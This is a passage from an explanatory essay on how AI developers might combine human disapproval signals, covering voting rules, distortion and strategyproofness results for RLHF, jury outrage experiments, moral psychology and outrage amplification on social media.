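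Choosing a single winner also hides how acceptable the losers are. In the sore-knee example, C loses to both other replies although nobody gives it more than 2. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, asked 20 Malaysians to judge replies to 107 prompts on locally sensitive subjects. Three people saw each prompt and marked each of its three replies as acceptable or not. On 79% of the prompts, at least two of the three people accepted more than one reply. Replies in one of the three positions won on only 14 prompts but had majority acceptance on 73. A majority could be only two people, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the study gives a clear reason not to treat a lost comparison as an objection.

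### Distortion: how much a comparison can cost

Breaking an axiom may leave people much worse off or only slightly worse off. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure this loss using distortion. They give each person a utility between 0 and 1 for each reply, representing how good the reply is by that person's own standards. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any available policy could achieve to the average utility of the policy a method actually produces.

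Suppose we calculate each person's utility in the sore-knee example by subtracting their disapproval score from ten and dividing the result by ten. The average utility is then 0.77 for A, 0.81 for B and 0.82 for C, so C's average is only 1.06 times A's and 1.01 times B's. The choice of which to release has little effect on the average, but it matters a great deal to the ten people who object to A and B, and the average doesn't show that they bear the loss.

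The worst case can be much more serious. Gölz and colleagues assume that people usually choose the reply they prefer, but make more mistakes when the difference is small. The probability of choosing the better reply is sigmoid(s × difference in utility), where s measures how consistently people's choices follow their preferences. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

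(s / 2) × (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s)).

This is about 2.5 when s = 5 and about 5 when s = 10. Collecting more comparisons from new people does not lower it.

The proof uses a minority whose strong preference no rule can detect. Suppose s = 5 and 9% of people get a utility of 1 from one special reply and nothing from any other. The remaining 91% get nothing from the special reply and 0.04 from each of the others. Nearly everyone in the minority chooses the special reply, while the majority choose against it only slightly more often than chance because they barely care. Every comparison therefore splits almost exactly 50–50. The special reply has 2.5 times the average utility of the others, but a developer who sees only the comparisons can do no better than guess which reply it is.

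Asking each person for several comparisons could reveal the minority, because its members would consistently choose the same reply. But Gölz and colleagues show that the same limit applies to any rule that never picks a reply that loses to every other reply. Borda count and most other respected voting rules have this property. In the sore-knee example, such a rule would exclude C because it loses to both A and B, even though it has the lowest total disapproval.

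Borda count's worst case is always higher than the limit and at most its square, so it lies between 2.5 and 6.4 when s = 5. Nash learning from human feedback reaches the limit. It looks for a mixture of replies that no other mixture would beat on average, rather than giving each reply a score. Despite its worst-case guarantee, it isn't the best method in every case. In the sore-knee example, it would always choose A, which has the highest total disapproval.

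Standard RLHF may do much worse once training keeps the model close to its starting point. Suppose a popular reply appears in most comparisons, but the starting model almost never produces it. Training fits the scores mainly to comparisons with that reply, and may rank the replies the model can give in the wrong order. Gölz and colleagues show that distortion can then grow exponentially with s, or without limit for some ways of choosing pairs. They raise the same concern about public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, which ranks chatbots by fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to users' votes. The top chatbot there may be much less useful to the average user than one ranked below it.

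Much of this loss comes from giving everyone the same reply. If the developer could give A to the 55, B to the 35 and C to the ten, total disapproval would fall from 180 to 35. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) developed a method for chatbots that know something about their users. The method extends the best possible distortion guarantee to every group on a list at once, even if they overlap. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person for training, the average distortion in the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning.

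Personalisation helps with the warfarin question only if the chatbot knows which users take blood thinners and those users recognise the danger. Users who don't know about the interaction might like A, and personalisation would then give the harmful reply to the people it could hurt.

### Why totals reward exaggeration

Rules that use intensity can detect a minority that objects strongly, but they also give people a reason to overstate their objections. The 35 people in the sore-knee example prefer B, but C wins because it has the lowest total. If each of them raises their score for C from 2 to 3, C's total becomes 215 and B wins with 190. Eleven of the 35 could also make B win by adding one point each, as could two of them by giving C a 10. On a scale with no upper limit, one person would be enough.

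Every extra point someone reports against a reply adds a full point to its total, whether or not it reflects a real feeling. Others can respond by exaggerating too. After the 35 raise their scores for C, the 55 could each add one point to both B and C, bringing the totals to 230 for A, 245 for B and 270 for C. A would then win. The result would depend on who exaggerated most, and honest scorers would lose influence.

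The medians do not change when the 35 raise their scores for C, because 65 people still give it 2 or less. Raising a score that is already above the median does not move the median. A person can still move it by shifting a score from one side to the other, so the lowest-median rule limits the effect of exaggeration, but dishonest scoring can still change the result.

The incentive to misreport remains even when intensity is removed. The 55 people prefer A, which loses to B under Borda count by 120 points to 125. If six of them falsely rank C above B, B falls to 119 points and A wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that because reward models follow Borda count, raters may also have a reason to misreport.

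A rule is strategyproof if nobody can get a result they prefer by misreporting. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) showed that two existing training methods designed for people with diverse preferences are not strategyproof. For one of them, a single dishonest rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad. In the paper's example, a rater who disagrees strongly with everyone else gains a large influence over the policy that training selects by claiming to care intensely about a feature that matters to nobody.

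Preventing manipulation altogether can make the resulting policy much worse. A classic result in voting theory shows that, unless preferences have some special structure, a strategyproof rule must either always follow one particular person or always choose between the same two options. Kleine Buening and colleagues use this result to show that any strategyproof training method may do k times worse than the best policy, where k is the number of raters. For example, a method that followed one person would fail if everyone else wanted the opposite.

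The proposed compromise estimates how much each rater values each feature, takes the median across raters, and chooses a policy cautiously to allow for errors in the estimates. Raters can gain less by lying as each of them supplies more comparisons. This guarantee holds only if training can adjust the features independently, for instance by making replies more cautious without making them less friendly. Each rater must also supply enough comparisons for their preferences to be estimated separately, and most chatbot users supply very few.

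*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) is more favourable to ordinary RLHF. It considers a model that faces only choices between two options and answers each in proportion to people's votes. Each vote records which side a person takes but not how strongly, so exaggeration gains nothing and a false vote only helps the side the voter opposes. The paper shows that RLHF works this way if the questions in training match those in use and people's choices follow their preferences without error. The six people who bury B can gain only because there is a third reply to put above it and the developer releases the single highest-scoring reply. Whether RLHF rewards dishonesty therefore depends partly on how hard training pushes the model towards the top-scoring reply.

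A simple strategyproof rule, under which nobody can gain by lying, is to pick one of the 100 people at random and release their favourite. A would win with a probability of 55%, B with 35% and C with 10%, for an expected total of 211, but the ten would probably get a reply they detest. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the loss from such rules has no upper limit in the worst case, which arises when a small group cares intensely about something and a large majority mildly prefers the opposite. This pattern did not occur in their four data sets, and the loss was limited in all four, which covered kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot replies.

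They also tested rules that protect individuals directly. Among 2,387 people who had compared chatbot replies, every method without such protection left some people worse off, by their own preferences, than a random choice between the two replies would have. Setting a minimum for each person's welfare prevented this but lowered average welfare, and a small number of people accounted for most of the reduction. These minimums depend on reported preferences, so someone who overstates an objection could obtain protection they don't need. The simple worst-group rule has the same weakness. If the 55 people all raised their score for C to 10, A would win, because its worst-group average of 9 would then be the lowest.

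### The dispute over intensity

The choice between these rules depends largely on whether developers should collect cardinal feedback, which records how much better or worse one reply is than another, or only ordinal feedback, which records which is better. The strongest reason to collect cardinal feedback is that comparisons do not show how bad an outcome is. The ten people in the sore-knee example produce the same comparisons whether they score the replies 9, 10 and 0 or 1, 2 and 0, but the reply with the lowest total is C in one case and B in the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that even unlimited comparisons cannot always identify which replies have the highest average utility.

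Training trades some prompts off against others even when developers don't measure how strongly people prefer one reply to another. When Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 test examples through a training run on ordinary comparisons, the fit improved overall but got worse on 27% of the prompts. Nothing in the data showed whether those losses involved spelling or medical safety. The Bradley-Terry formula estimates the strength of a preference from how often people choose one reply over the other, but most data sets contain only one comparison of any given pair. The amounts that Whitfill and Slocum's raters were willing to pay also clustered more tightly than the formula assumes.

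The traditional objection to numerical scores is that they are noisy, tiring to give and inconsistent between raters. Whitfill and Slocum partly answer this objection with results from five raters, but they designed their method to represent a single developer's preferences and say explicitly that they are not trying to combine the preferences of different people.

Combining people's scores requires comparing how strongly they feel, which can't be determined from the scores alone. One person may give a 10 to mortal danger and another to a wasted minute. Whitfill and Slocum put raters on a common scale by dividing each person's amounts by their standard deviation, a measure of how widely those amounts vary. The same adjustment to the disapproval scores in the sore-knee example changes the totals to about 132 for A, 118 for B and 191 for C. C goes from the best reply to the worst because the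 adjustment shrinks the large differences reported by the ten and expands the small ones reported by the 55.

We can't tell from the scores alone whether the adjustment improves the decision. It removes an exaggeration if the ten are forum members who always use the ends of the scale, but it removes a valid warning if they take warfarin. Leaving the scores alone requires an equally strong assumption, that a point from one person is equal to a point from any other.

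Measuring disapproval in money does not make it comparable across people. Whitfill and Slocum chose money because $5 is worth five times as much as $1, but a dollar usually matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. If users rather than hired raters named the amounts, wealthy users' complaints would tend to count for more. Wojtowicz and colleagues justify adding up utilities with a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which derives a weighted sum from basic conditions on rational choice. The theorem does not determine what weight each person should have.

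Methods that infer intensity from choices implicitly make a similar comparison. People choose less consistently when they hardly care, so if someone chose between the same two replies many times, the share of choices for each would show how strongly that person preferred one to the other. But Gölz and colleagues use one value of s for everyone, which assumes that a given difference in utility makes all people equally consistent. A careful person with weak preferences and a careless person with strong ones might make the same choices. Halpern and colleagues mention response times as further evidence of intensity, but some people read faster than others.

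Giving strong feelings too much weight is also risky. Siththaranjan and colleagues, whose admissions example shows the harm of ignoring a minority, warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous". An intense objection may come from someone in danger, but also from someone who is angry on behalf of a political camp or wants more influence over the result.

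The case for cardinal feedback is therefore strongest when hired raters with no stake in the decision judge how serious an error is. Such raters have little reason to exaggerate, and a developer can make their scores easier to compare by giving them all the same examples of minor and serious errors. The case is weaker for users' complaints, because users differ in how they use a scale and may gain by overstating. A developer can still use intense complaints to decide which replies to check first.

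### The rules compared

The table shows how each rule treats the volume, intensity and breadth of disapproval. It omits bridging because the sore-knee example has no record of past disagreements. Bridging needs that record because it counts a judgment only to the extent that people who usually disagree share it.

| Rule | Winner | Volume | Intensity | Breadth | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
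| Fewest complainers | A, B or C, depending on the cutoff | Counts everyone above the cutoff; counting clicks instead lets one person count many times | Matters only at the cutoff | Counts people, but not different kinds of people | A small change in the cutoff can change the winner |
| Pairwise majority | A | Counts the people on each side of each pair | Ignored | More than half is enough | Overrides a minority in serious danger; majorities can form a cycle |
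| Borda count (standard reward models) | B | Adds up all comparisons, so people who make more of them have more influence | Ignored, apart from the order of the replies | Rewards replies that few people rank last | Near-copies and false rankings can change the winner |
| Lowest median | A | Depends on which side of the median people fall | Has no effect beyond the median | Nearly half can object without effect | Misses severe objections from any minority |
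| Lowest total | C | Every signal adds to the total | Counts in full | A few intense objections can outweigh many mild ones | Rewards exaggeration; assumes that one person's point equals another's |
| Least-bad worst group | C | Ignores the size of each group | Counts in full within each group | Protects every group that the developer has defined | One group can block a reply by exaggerating; misses people outside the defined groups |

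## Experiments on outrage and harm

Any rule that counts how strongly people disapprove, such as choosing the reply with the lowest total disapproval, assumes that people object more strongly to worse outcomes. Researchers can rarely test this with records of real complaints, because more harmful acts often differ in other ways too, such as how careless or dishonest they look. In an experiment, they can describe the same act to everyone and vary only the injury that follows. Some of the best-known experiments of this kind began with a problem in American courts.

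### Outrage, punishment and dollars

Juries in most US states can award punitive damages, which are added to compensation to punish the defendant and deter others. By the 1990s critics were comparing these awards to a lottery. One Alabama jury valued a man's loss at $4,000 but awarded him $4 million in punitive damages because BMW had repainted his new car without telling him.

In *Assessing Punitive Damages* (1997), Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade looked for the source of this unpredictability. They recruited 899 people from the voter rolls of Travis County, Texas, and gave each ten short personal injury cases in which a customer sued a company. They asked respondents to assume the customer had already won $200,000 in compensation. One group rated how outrageous the company's behaviour was, from 0 to 6. Another rated how much punishment the company deserved, also from 0 to 6, and a third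 decided how many dollars it should pay in punitive damages. The ten cases came in 28 versions, which differed in the size of the company and, for four of the cases, in the severity of the injury.

Demographic groups ranked the cases almost identically. Across the 28 versions, the average punishment ratings of men and women correlated at 0.97, and those of the highest and lowest income groups at 0.99. The figures for race and age were similar. Women were harsher than men by about half a point on the outrage scale. These averages hide considerable disagreement between individuals, and the researchers thought that groups might differ more over matters such as civil rights.

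To estimate how well juries would agree, the researchers drew 12 answers at random for each case and took the median as a simulated jury's verdict. They repeated this many times and compared one set of verdicts with another. *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards* (Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein, 1998) gives a more technical account of the same study.

| | Outrage (0–6) | Punishment (0–6) | Dollars |
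|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between sets of 12-person juries | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.42 |
| Correlation between sets of 30-person juries | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Effect of a more serious injury | None found | Up by about 0.3 points | Up from $727,599 to $1,171,251 |
| Effect of a larger company | None found | None found | Up from $526,398 to $1,009,994 |

### Scaling without a modulus

The outrage and punishment scales are bounded. On the outrage scale, 0 meant "completely acceptable" and 6 meant "absolutely outrageous". The dollar scale has a meaningful zero but no upper limit. When psychologists use an unbounded scale in the laboratory, they often supply a modulus, a reference value that people use to decide how large their numbers should be. For instance, they might play a noise and tell everyone to call its loudness 5.

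Without a modulus, people choose their own. One listener may call a noise 200 and another may call it 10. If the first then calls a second noise 500, the other will probably call it 25. Both think the second noise is two and a half times as loud, but their numbers differ by a factor of twenty. Sunstein and colleagues argue that jurors who set punitive damages are in the same position. They may agree on how badly a company behaved and still award very different amounts, because they have no standard for how much outrage a million dollars expresses. In the case with the highest punishment ratings, the median award was $2 million, but the awards of 95% of simulated juries fell between $500,000 and $15 million.

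People's punishment ratings predicted dollar awards better than their own dollar figures did. The researchers used the whole sample to work out the typical award for each punishment rating, then converted the ratings of 12-person juries into dollars. In 25 of the 28 versions, the converted ratings were closer to the whole sample's median award than the verdicts of dollar juries were. For the typical case, the dollar juries' error was more than twice that of the converted ratings.

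The same difficulty arises when raters price their preferences in dollars, as Whitfill and Slocum's raters did. Rescaling each person's amounts can remove real differences between people along with arbitrary ones. A bounded scale with labelled ends avoids part of the problem.

Context also affected the ratings. Respondents tended to place the first case they saw near the middle of the scale. When they could compare cases, they rated serious ones as more serious and mild ones as milder. Chatbot users usually rate one reply at a time, so their ratings may understate the difference between a trivial fault and a dangerous one. A developer can show hired raters examples of both before they start. Better scales and examples make ratings more consistent, but the ratings may still measure something other than harm.

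### When only the injury changed

For four of the cases, the researchers wrote one version with a milder injury and one with a more serious injury, keeping the company's conduct the same. No respondent saw both. The more serious injury did not affect outrage, and it raised punishment ratings by an average of only about 0.3 points. The company's conduct had a much larger effect, with average ratings ranging from about 0.5 to 5.1 across the different cases.

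Dollar awards were 61% higher when the injury was more serious. They also nearly doubled when the company was larger, even though its conduct and the injury were the same. Of the three measures, dollar awards were the only one that responded strongly to harm, but they were also the least consistent. A high award could therefore reflect a serious injury, a rich defendant or a juror who tends to choose large numbers.

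These results suggest that once people know what someone did, the strength of their outrage is weak evidence of how much damage followed. It may still be evidence of risk. A company that ignores safety warnings will injure more people on average than a careful one, even if a particular customer is only bruised. Similarly, telling people they can take ibuprofen with warfarin is dangerous whether or not a given reader bleeds, so a person who condemns the advice equally in both cases is not making a mistake. But the most outrageous conduct may not be the most dangerous. A rude refusal could easily provoke more anger than a friendly answer that is wrong about a drug.

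Every case in the experiment involved an injury, so it could only compare greater harm with lesser harm. Every customer had received the same $200,000 in compensation, which may have led respondents to treat the injuries as more alike than they were. Respondents read brief summaries without the arguments lawyers on each side would have made. Exxon, which was then contesting a $5 billion punitive award over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, paid for the research, although the authors state that the company bears no responsibility for their conclusions.

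### What discussion did to the verdicts

The simulated juries never met, but *The outrage heuristic* (Sunstein, 2024) describes a later study in which about 3,000 people eligible for jury service deliberated in groups of six. Each person first made a private judgment, using a scale from 0 (none) to 8 (extremely severe) for punishment. The group then had to reach a unanimous verdict.

Discussion pushed punishment ratings away from the middle. When the median private rating was 4 or more, the group's verdict tended to be higher than that median, and when it was below 4, the verdict tended to be lower. In one case, a man nearly drowned because of a defect in a yacht. Individuals were already outraged, and groups became more so. In another, a shopper fell when an escalator stopped suddenly. Most individuals saw this as an accident, and groups were even more lenient.

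Dollar awards rose after discussion even when they started low, but high awards rose most. In the yacht case, the median award was $450,000 among individuals and $1,000,000 among juries. In 27% of cases, the jury's award matched or exceeded the highest figure any member had proposed in private. Members of one jury had proposed amounts between $200,000 and $10 million, then agreed on $50 million. Juries whose members disagreed at first shifted as much as others.

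These jurors had all read the same case, so they had little separate evidence to combine. Some may have made good points that others had missed, but such points seem unlikely to justify doubling the award for a defective yacht. Discussion can thus make disapproval more intense, much as copying increases the amount of it. A furious social media thread about a chatbot could have begun with mild complaints, especially since likes and shares may also teach people to express more outrage.

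### The outrage heuristic and harm that goes undetected

Sunstein argues that people use an outrage heuristic, a mental shortcut in which they base a punishment on how outraged they feel. He and his co-authors tested this account against the economic theory of deterrence, under which penalties should be larger for wrongs that are harder to detect. If only half of the customers a company injures win compensation, the company pays for only half the harm it causes. Under the theory, courts should therefore double the total payment in the cases that succeed.

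Ordinary people did not follow this reasoning. In one experiment, different people read the same case with different probabilities of detection. The probability had no effect on their awards, even when the researchers drew attention to it. In a second experiment, a strong majority disapproved when officials reduced penalties for easily detected wrongs or raised them for hard-to-detect ones.

Many harms a chatbot might cause are hard to detect. Suppose only one in 50 people who bleed after following its advice connects the bleeding with the chatbot and complains. Each complaint then represents about 50 injuries, but we have no reason to expect the person who complains to be angrier than if all 50 had complained. Weighting complaints by intensity therefore will not make up for the 49 that are missing.

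Sunstein concludes that, by utilitarian standards, a justice system built on this heuristic will make serious and systematic errors. A retributivist, who believes punishment should fit the wrongness of the act, would dispute this. An act does not become worse because it is hard to detect, so ignoring the odds of detection when setting a punishment may not be an error. This argument defends outrage as a guide to what wrongdoers deserve, but a developer may instead want to know how many people a reply has injured.

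### Anger and concern for victims

The evidence is mixed on whether outrage arises mainly from sympathy for people who suffer, which would make it a natural sign of suffering. Nautilus' *The Case for Being Skeptical of Moral Outrage* describes four experiments in which 1,065 people read about hypothetical moral transgressions and reported their anger and their empathy for the victims. Their outrage was mostly independent of their empathy. It depended on whether they saw the behaviour as intrinsically wrong, even if it harmed nobody. The article does not name the research, but it is probably by Hechler and Kessler (2018), who published the data for the paper *On the difference between moral outrage and empathic anger*.

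Other researchers doubt that moral outrage in this sense is common. The blog post *Do you get “morally outraged” or just “angry”?* reproduces a summary of two experiments designed to distinguish it from anger at being harmed and anger on behalf of a victim one cares about. The researchers found evidence of both kinds of anger but little of moral outrage. Participants thought unfair treatment was just as unfair when the victim was a stranger as when they were the victim, but this judgment alone did not seem to make them angry. If that is generally true, angry complaints should come mainly from people who were harmed or who care about someone who was, and anger would be better evidence of harm than the Nautilus article suggests.

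Anger is also a vague signal. Landmann and Hess (2017), in *Testing moral foundation theory*, asked 195 people to rate their emotions after reading about different kinds of moral violation. Compassion was associated with violations of care, and disgust with violations of purity. Anger, rage, contempt and resentment were not associated with any single kind. An angry message about a chatbot's reply therefore shows that the writer objects, but not whether they object to an injury, a broken promise or an insult to a religion. Compassion for a particular person may be a more specific sign of harm, though nobody in this study was responding to a chatbot.

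People may also condemn an act more strongly because of facts unrelated to its effects. *Breaking the law makes people seem less moral* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2026) describes research in which people judged the same act to be more wrong when they learned that it was illegal, even if the person who did it did not know about the law. In another study that Nautilus describes, researchers divided participants into groups based on a computer task. On average, participants rated identical behaviour as fairer when it came from a member of their own group. People might likewise object more to a chatbot's reply if they learn that it broke a law or came from an unpopular company, even though the reply does no more damage.

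### The dispute over harmless wrongs

Psychologists disagree about why people condemn acts that appear to hurt nobody. Jonathan Haidt and other supporters of moral foundations theory hold that harm is one of several moral concerns, which also include loyalty, authority and purity. In one of Haidt's best-known stories, a brother and sister have sex once, in secret, using contraception, and neither regrets it. Many people still call this wrong, even though the story rules out every harm they can think of.

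In a 1993 study, Haidt, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias asked 360 people in Brazil and the United States about offensive but victimless acts, such as cleaning a toilet with a flag. Students at elite universities mostly treated these acts as matters of convention or personal taste, while most other participants considered them morally wrong. Among those who condemned the acts, emotional reactions predicted their judgments better than beliefs about harm did.

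Kurt Gray and Chelsea Schein argue instead that people condemn an act when they perceive harm in it. On this view, readers of the sibling story do not accept that it is harmless, even though the researcher wrote that nobody was hurt. They may suspect that one of the siblings will regret what happened, or that the family will suffer.

Haidt's supporters can reply that people invent these harms to justify a judgment they have already made. Gray, Schein and Adrian Ward tested this in 2014 and found that people saw victims in supposedly harmless wrongs even when they had to answer quickly. This makes it less likely that the harms are slow, deliberate rationalisations. The judgment could still come first, though, because an immediate feeling that an act is wrong could lead people to see a victim.

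Critics also object that nothing could refute the theory if every condemnation counts as proof that someone perceived harm. If a woman condemns a stranger for disturbing a grave, defenders of the theory can explain her reaction by saying that she believes the dead can suffer, but they could not have predicted it without knowing her beliefs. Defenders can answer that perceived harm can be measured. Researchers can ask one group how much suffering each act causes and another how wrong it is, then check whether the answers match.

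Under both theories, people can condemn something that causes no harm. If Haidt is right, some objections are about purity or loyalty and have nothing to do with injury. If Gray is right, every moral objection reflects perceived harm, but the perception may be wrong. For example, a parent may mistakenly believe that a chatbot's story about witches endangers a child. Under Gray's theory, such false alarms should be common, because humans evolved to see threats readily when missing a real one could be fatal.

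A developer can avoid part of this dispute by asking people who object to a reply to say whom it harmed and how. Some answers may be rationalisations, but someone can check an answer such as "my father stopped taking his heart medicine", whereas a record of the user's anger contains no claim of harm to check.

### Moralised opposition to AI

Some people object to AI itself rather than to anything a particular system has done. Victória Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues found in *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* that most participants did not oppose AI, but most of those who did said they would not change their view even if AI proved beneficial. A later version, based on representative samples of Americans, found that between 6% and 44% were outright opposed, depending on the application. Most opponents said they would not change their minds however much good an application did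 or however little harm it caused.

Another version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* reports results separately for four AI applications. Most opponents of AI-generated art, AI companions and legal AI disregarded the possible risks and benefits, but this was not true of opponents of the fourth, apparently chatbots. People's attitudes to the four applications were also closely related. The researchers attribute this to a single tendency to see AI in moral terms, which they think comes first and shapes what people later say about AI's effects.

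This kind of objection is not evidence of which outputs are harmful. Someone who would object to any AI-written legal letter, whatever its effects, is equally likely to object to a harmless letter and a harmful one, so the likelihood ratio is 1. But these views may be less fixed than the survey suggests. People can be wrong about what would change their minds, and some may not have accepted the premise that AI could be so beneficial, just as readers may not accept that the siblings' secret is harmless.

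Moral opponents also use AI less. In a grading task, participants who scored one standard deviation higher on moralisation used AI 42% less, even when it would have benefited them. People who refuse to use a chatbot cannot give its responses a thumbs-down, so moral opposition probably influences public complaints more than product feedback. A developer who pools the two would mix signals with very different likelihood ratios.

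Campaigns can change how many people hold such views. In three experiments reported in *Moral Frames Are Persuasive and Moralize Attitudes*, 4,756 US adults read either messages opposing crime-surveillance technology or hiring algorithms, or control messages. Both moral and nonmoral arguments persuaded people, but moral arguments made their attitudes more moralised and nonmoral arguments made them less so. Disapproval of a technology can therefore become less responsive to consequences while the technology stays the same. In *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?*, Eriksson (2025) argues from a representative sample of 587 Americans' judgments of 100 AI applications that moral resistance to AI is systematic and predictable. But a developer could predict which applications people will reject without knowing which ones cause harm.

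Opponents of AI who are accused of ignoring the evidence can seriously reply that, according to deontological theories of ethics, some acts are wrong even when they have good consequences. *Deontological bars should reference the actor's beliefs* mentions an online poll that asked whether people would become a concentration camp guard if they expected to be only 90% as brutal as the average guard. Taking the job would reduce the prisoners' suffering, but it could still be wrong. Someone who thinks of AI companions in the same way has no reason to change position when a study finds that the companions make people happier. In *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?*, Oldemburgo de Mello (2026) accepts that such a position on AI could be reasonable, but asks whether it is, given what we know about AI and about how people come to moralise things.

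Some of these opponents may also be pointing to harm, because harm includes setbacks to people's rights. If a company trains an image model on an illustrator's work without permission, it may violate her rights even if she never loses a commission. A developer should take that complaint seriously as an argument about the whole practice, but it won't help identify which of the model's pictures are more harmful than others.

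### From written cases to chatbot replies

Psychologists call short written cases like these "vignettes". Their main advantage is that researchers can assign versions at random, so if awards are higher in the version with the worse injury, the injury must be the cause. Developers can rarely make this inference from logs of thumbs-down clicks. The vignette studies therefore give them a good reason to doubt that a stronger objection means a worse injury.

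Vignette experiments can't show how often people notice harm, or how often those who notice it would object without being asked, because researchers tell every participant what happened to the victim and then ask for a judgment. These experiments therefore can't provide an estimate of the likelihood ratio of real users' objections.

Vignette readers also judge what happened to strangers, whereas users often judge answers to their own questions. The experiments may therefore be better evidence of how the public would react to a screenshot of the warfarin reply than of what people who took the advice would click. The defendants in the punitive damages cases were companies, which people can blame for greed or carelessness. It is unclear whether people apply the same norms to a chatbot.

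Some evidence suggests that people's agreement with an answer depends partly on who they think wrote it. *A moral Turing test*, by Google DeepMind researchers, reports experiments in which people read justifications for moral and other choices, guessed whether a human or a language model had written each one, and said whether they agreed with it. They guessed correctly less than 75% of the time. They were less likely to agree with a justification if they believed that AI had written it, whether or not it had. Yet they had no overall preference for the human-written justifications, and in especially difficult moral cases they preferred the machine-written ones.

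This bias would affect some kinds of feedback more than others. If a rater knows that a chatbot wrote both replies in a comparison, a general dislike of AI should count equally against each and have little effect on the choice. But it could increase thumbs-down clicks on every reply. The bias can still affect comparisons to some extent, because length, typos and the use of "I" affected which justifications people thought were written by AI. Participants also tended to disagree with justifications that weighed costs against benefits. A medical reply that compares the risks of two painkillers might therefore lose approval even if the comparison is correct.

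A developer could adapt the punitive damages experiment to chatbot replies. Two groups of raters would read the same reply recommending ibuprofen to a man on warfarin. One group would learn that he bled and the other that he recovered without trouble, and both would rate how outrageous and how harmful the reply was. If only the harm ratings differed, the developer would know not to use outrage as a measure of injury. The experiment would not show what real users' clicks measure, because most people rate a reply before anyone knows the outcome and can react only to how good or dangerous the reply seems.

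## Social media records: how platforms amplify anger

If a screenshot of the warfarin reply went viral, the developer might face 50,000 angry posts in a day. Most would come from people who had already seen how others reacted and could expect likes for joining in. A ranking algorithm would also influence which posts spread. Researchers have used records from Twitter (now X) and Facebook to study how much these conditions add to the anger people express.

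### Learning to express outrage

Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021), in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, asked whether people express more outrage after others reward them for it. They first needed a way to detect outrage in millions of tweets. They defined a tweet as expressing moral outrage if the writer is reacting to a perceived violation of their morals, feels something like anger, disgust or contempt, and blames someone or wants them punished. Annotators applied this definition to 26,000 tweets, most of them about Brett Kavanaugh, a US Supreme Court nominee accused of sexual assault. Five liberals and five conservatives judged each Kavanaugh tweet.

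A program trained on these labels classified 75% of tweets correctly and agreed with expert annotators about as well as the experts agreed with one another. Its results correlated only weakly (0.11) with those of a program that detects negative feelings in general, such as sadness or fear.

The researchers then ran the program on 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. About half of these users had tweeted about Kavanaugh. The others, who were less political on average, had tweeted about the forcible removal of a passenger from an overbooked United Airlines plane. When the likes and shares for a user's outraged tweets doubled, the user typically expressed 2 to 3% more outrage the next day. This estimate adjusts for how often people tweeted, how many followers they had and how much outrage they had expressed in the previous week.

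The effect of one doubling is small, but popular users' feedback can grow much more than that. If every doubling had the same effect, a thousandfold rise in likes (about ten doublings) would be associated with 22 to 34% more outrage. Recent feedback made less difference to people who had used Twitter for longer, perhaps because they had already adjusted to their audience.

People also seem to match the outrage around them. Brady and colleagues estimated the political views of each user's friends and followers, expecting ideologically extreme networks to contain more outrage. Users in extreme networks expressed more outrage than users in moderate ones, even after adjusting for how extreme their own views were. They also responded less to likes. The researchers suggest that people whose feeds are full of outrage already know it is welcome, so likes tell them little, while people in moderate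 networks have to learn from reactions what their audience wants.

These records can't establish cause and effect, because people who are often outraged may also seek out extreme networks. The researchers therefore ran two experiments with 120 people each. Participants joined a simulated Twitter network and scrolled through 12 tweets. Nine expressed outrage for one group, and none did for the other. Everyone then chose 30 times whether to share an outraged tweet or a neutral one, and could earn a bonus by collecting likes.

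In the first experiment, outraged tweets earned more likes in both groups. After the outraged feed, the odds were about five to one that a participant's first choice would be an outraged tweet. After the neutral feed, they were 1.7 to one in favour of a neutral tweet. Both groups then learned to choose outrage more often, but the odds rose by about 10% per choice after the neutral feed and 4% after the outraged one. This matches the pattern on Twitter. However, participants were told to learn what the network liked, so the experiment shows that people can learn outrage from rewards but doesn't measure how often they do so in ordinary life.

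How much this weakens outrage as evidence of harm depends on whether the objections added by rewards are to harmful or harmless content. In the first chatbot example, readers objected to 10% of harmful replies and 1% of harmless ones, a likelihood ratio of 10. If likes multiplied both rates by 1.03, to 10.3% and 1.03%, the ratio would still be 10. But if people learned to condemn an extra two in every hundred replies of each kind, the rates would be 12% and 3%, and the ratio would fall to 4. Brady and colleagues did not measure harm, so we can't tell from their data which case applies. The second seems more likely among people who post mainly to please an audience, because condemning a harmless reply may get them just as many likes.

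### Does outrage really spread further?

Users of real platforms can learn outrage from likes and shares only if outraged posts attract more of them than other posts do. The best-known evidence that they do is a 2017 study of tweets about contentious topics, which counted words listed in both a dictionary of moral terms and a dictionary of emotional terms. Each such word in a tweet was associated with about 20% more retweets, an effect the researchers called moral contagion.

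In 2025, Brady, Rathje and colleagues repeated the analysis on 849,266 messages, after publicly registering their plan, and found an increase of 15% per word (*Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*). When they combined all the available data, from 27 studies by five independent laboratories, the increase was 12%, with a margin of error from 6% to 19%. The effect is probably real but smaller than the original estimate.

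### Readers overestimate the anger in posts

The 2021 study measured how much outrage people expressed, not how much they felt. *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks* (Brady, Luo and colleagues, 2023) compared the two. The researchers asked people who had just tweeted about US politics how outraged and how happy they had felt when writing. The 333 people who took part answered within 15 minutes of posting, according to *People systematically overperceive the level of moral outrage expressed in political tweets* (Dolan, 2023). The researchers then showed the tweets to 650 politically partisan observers, who each judged the feelings behind 30 of them.

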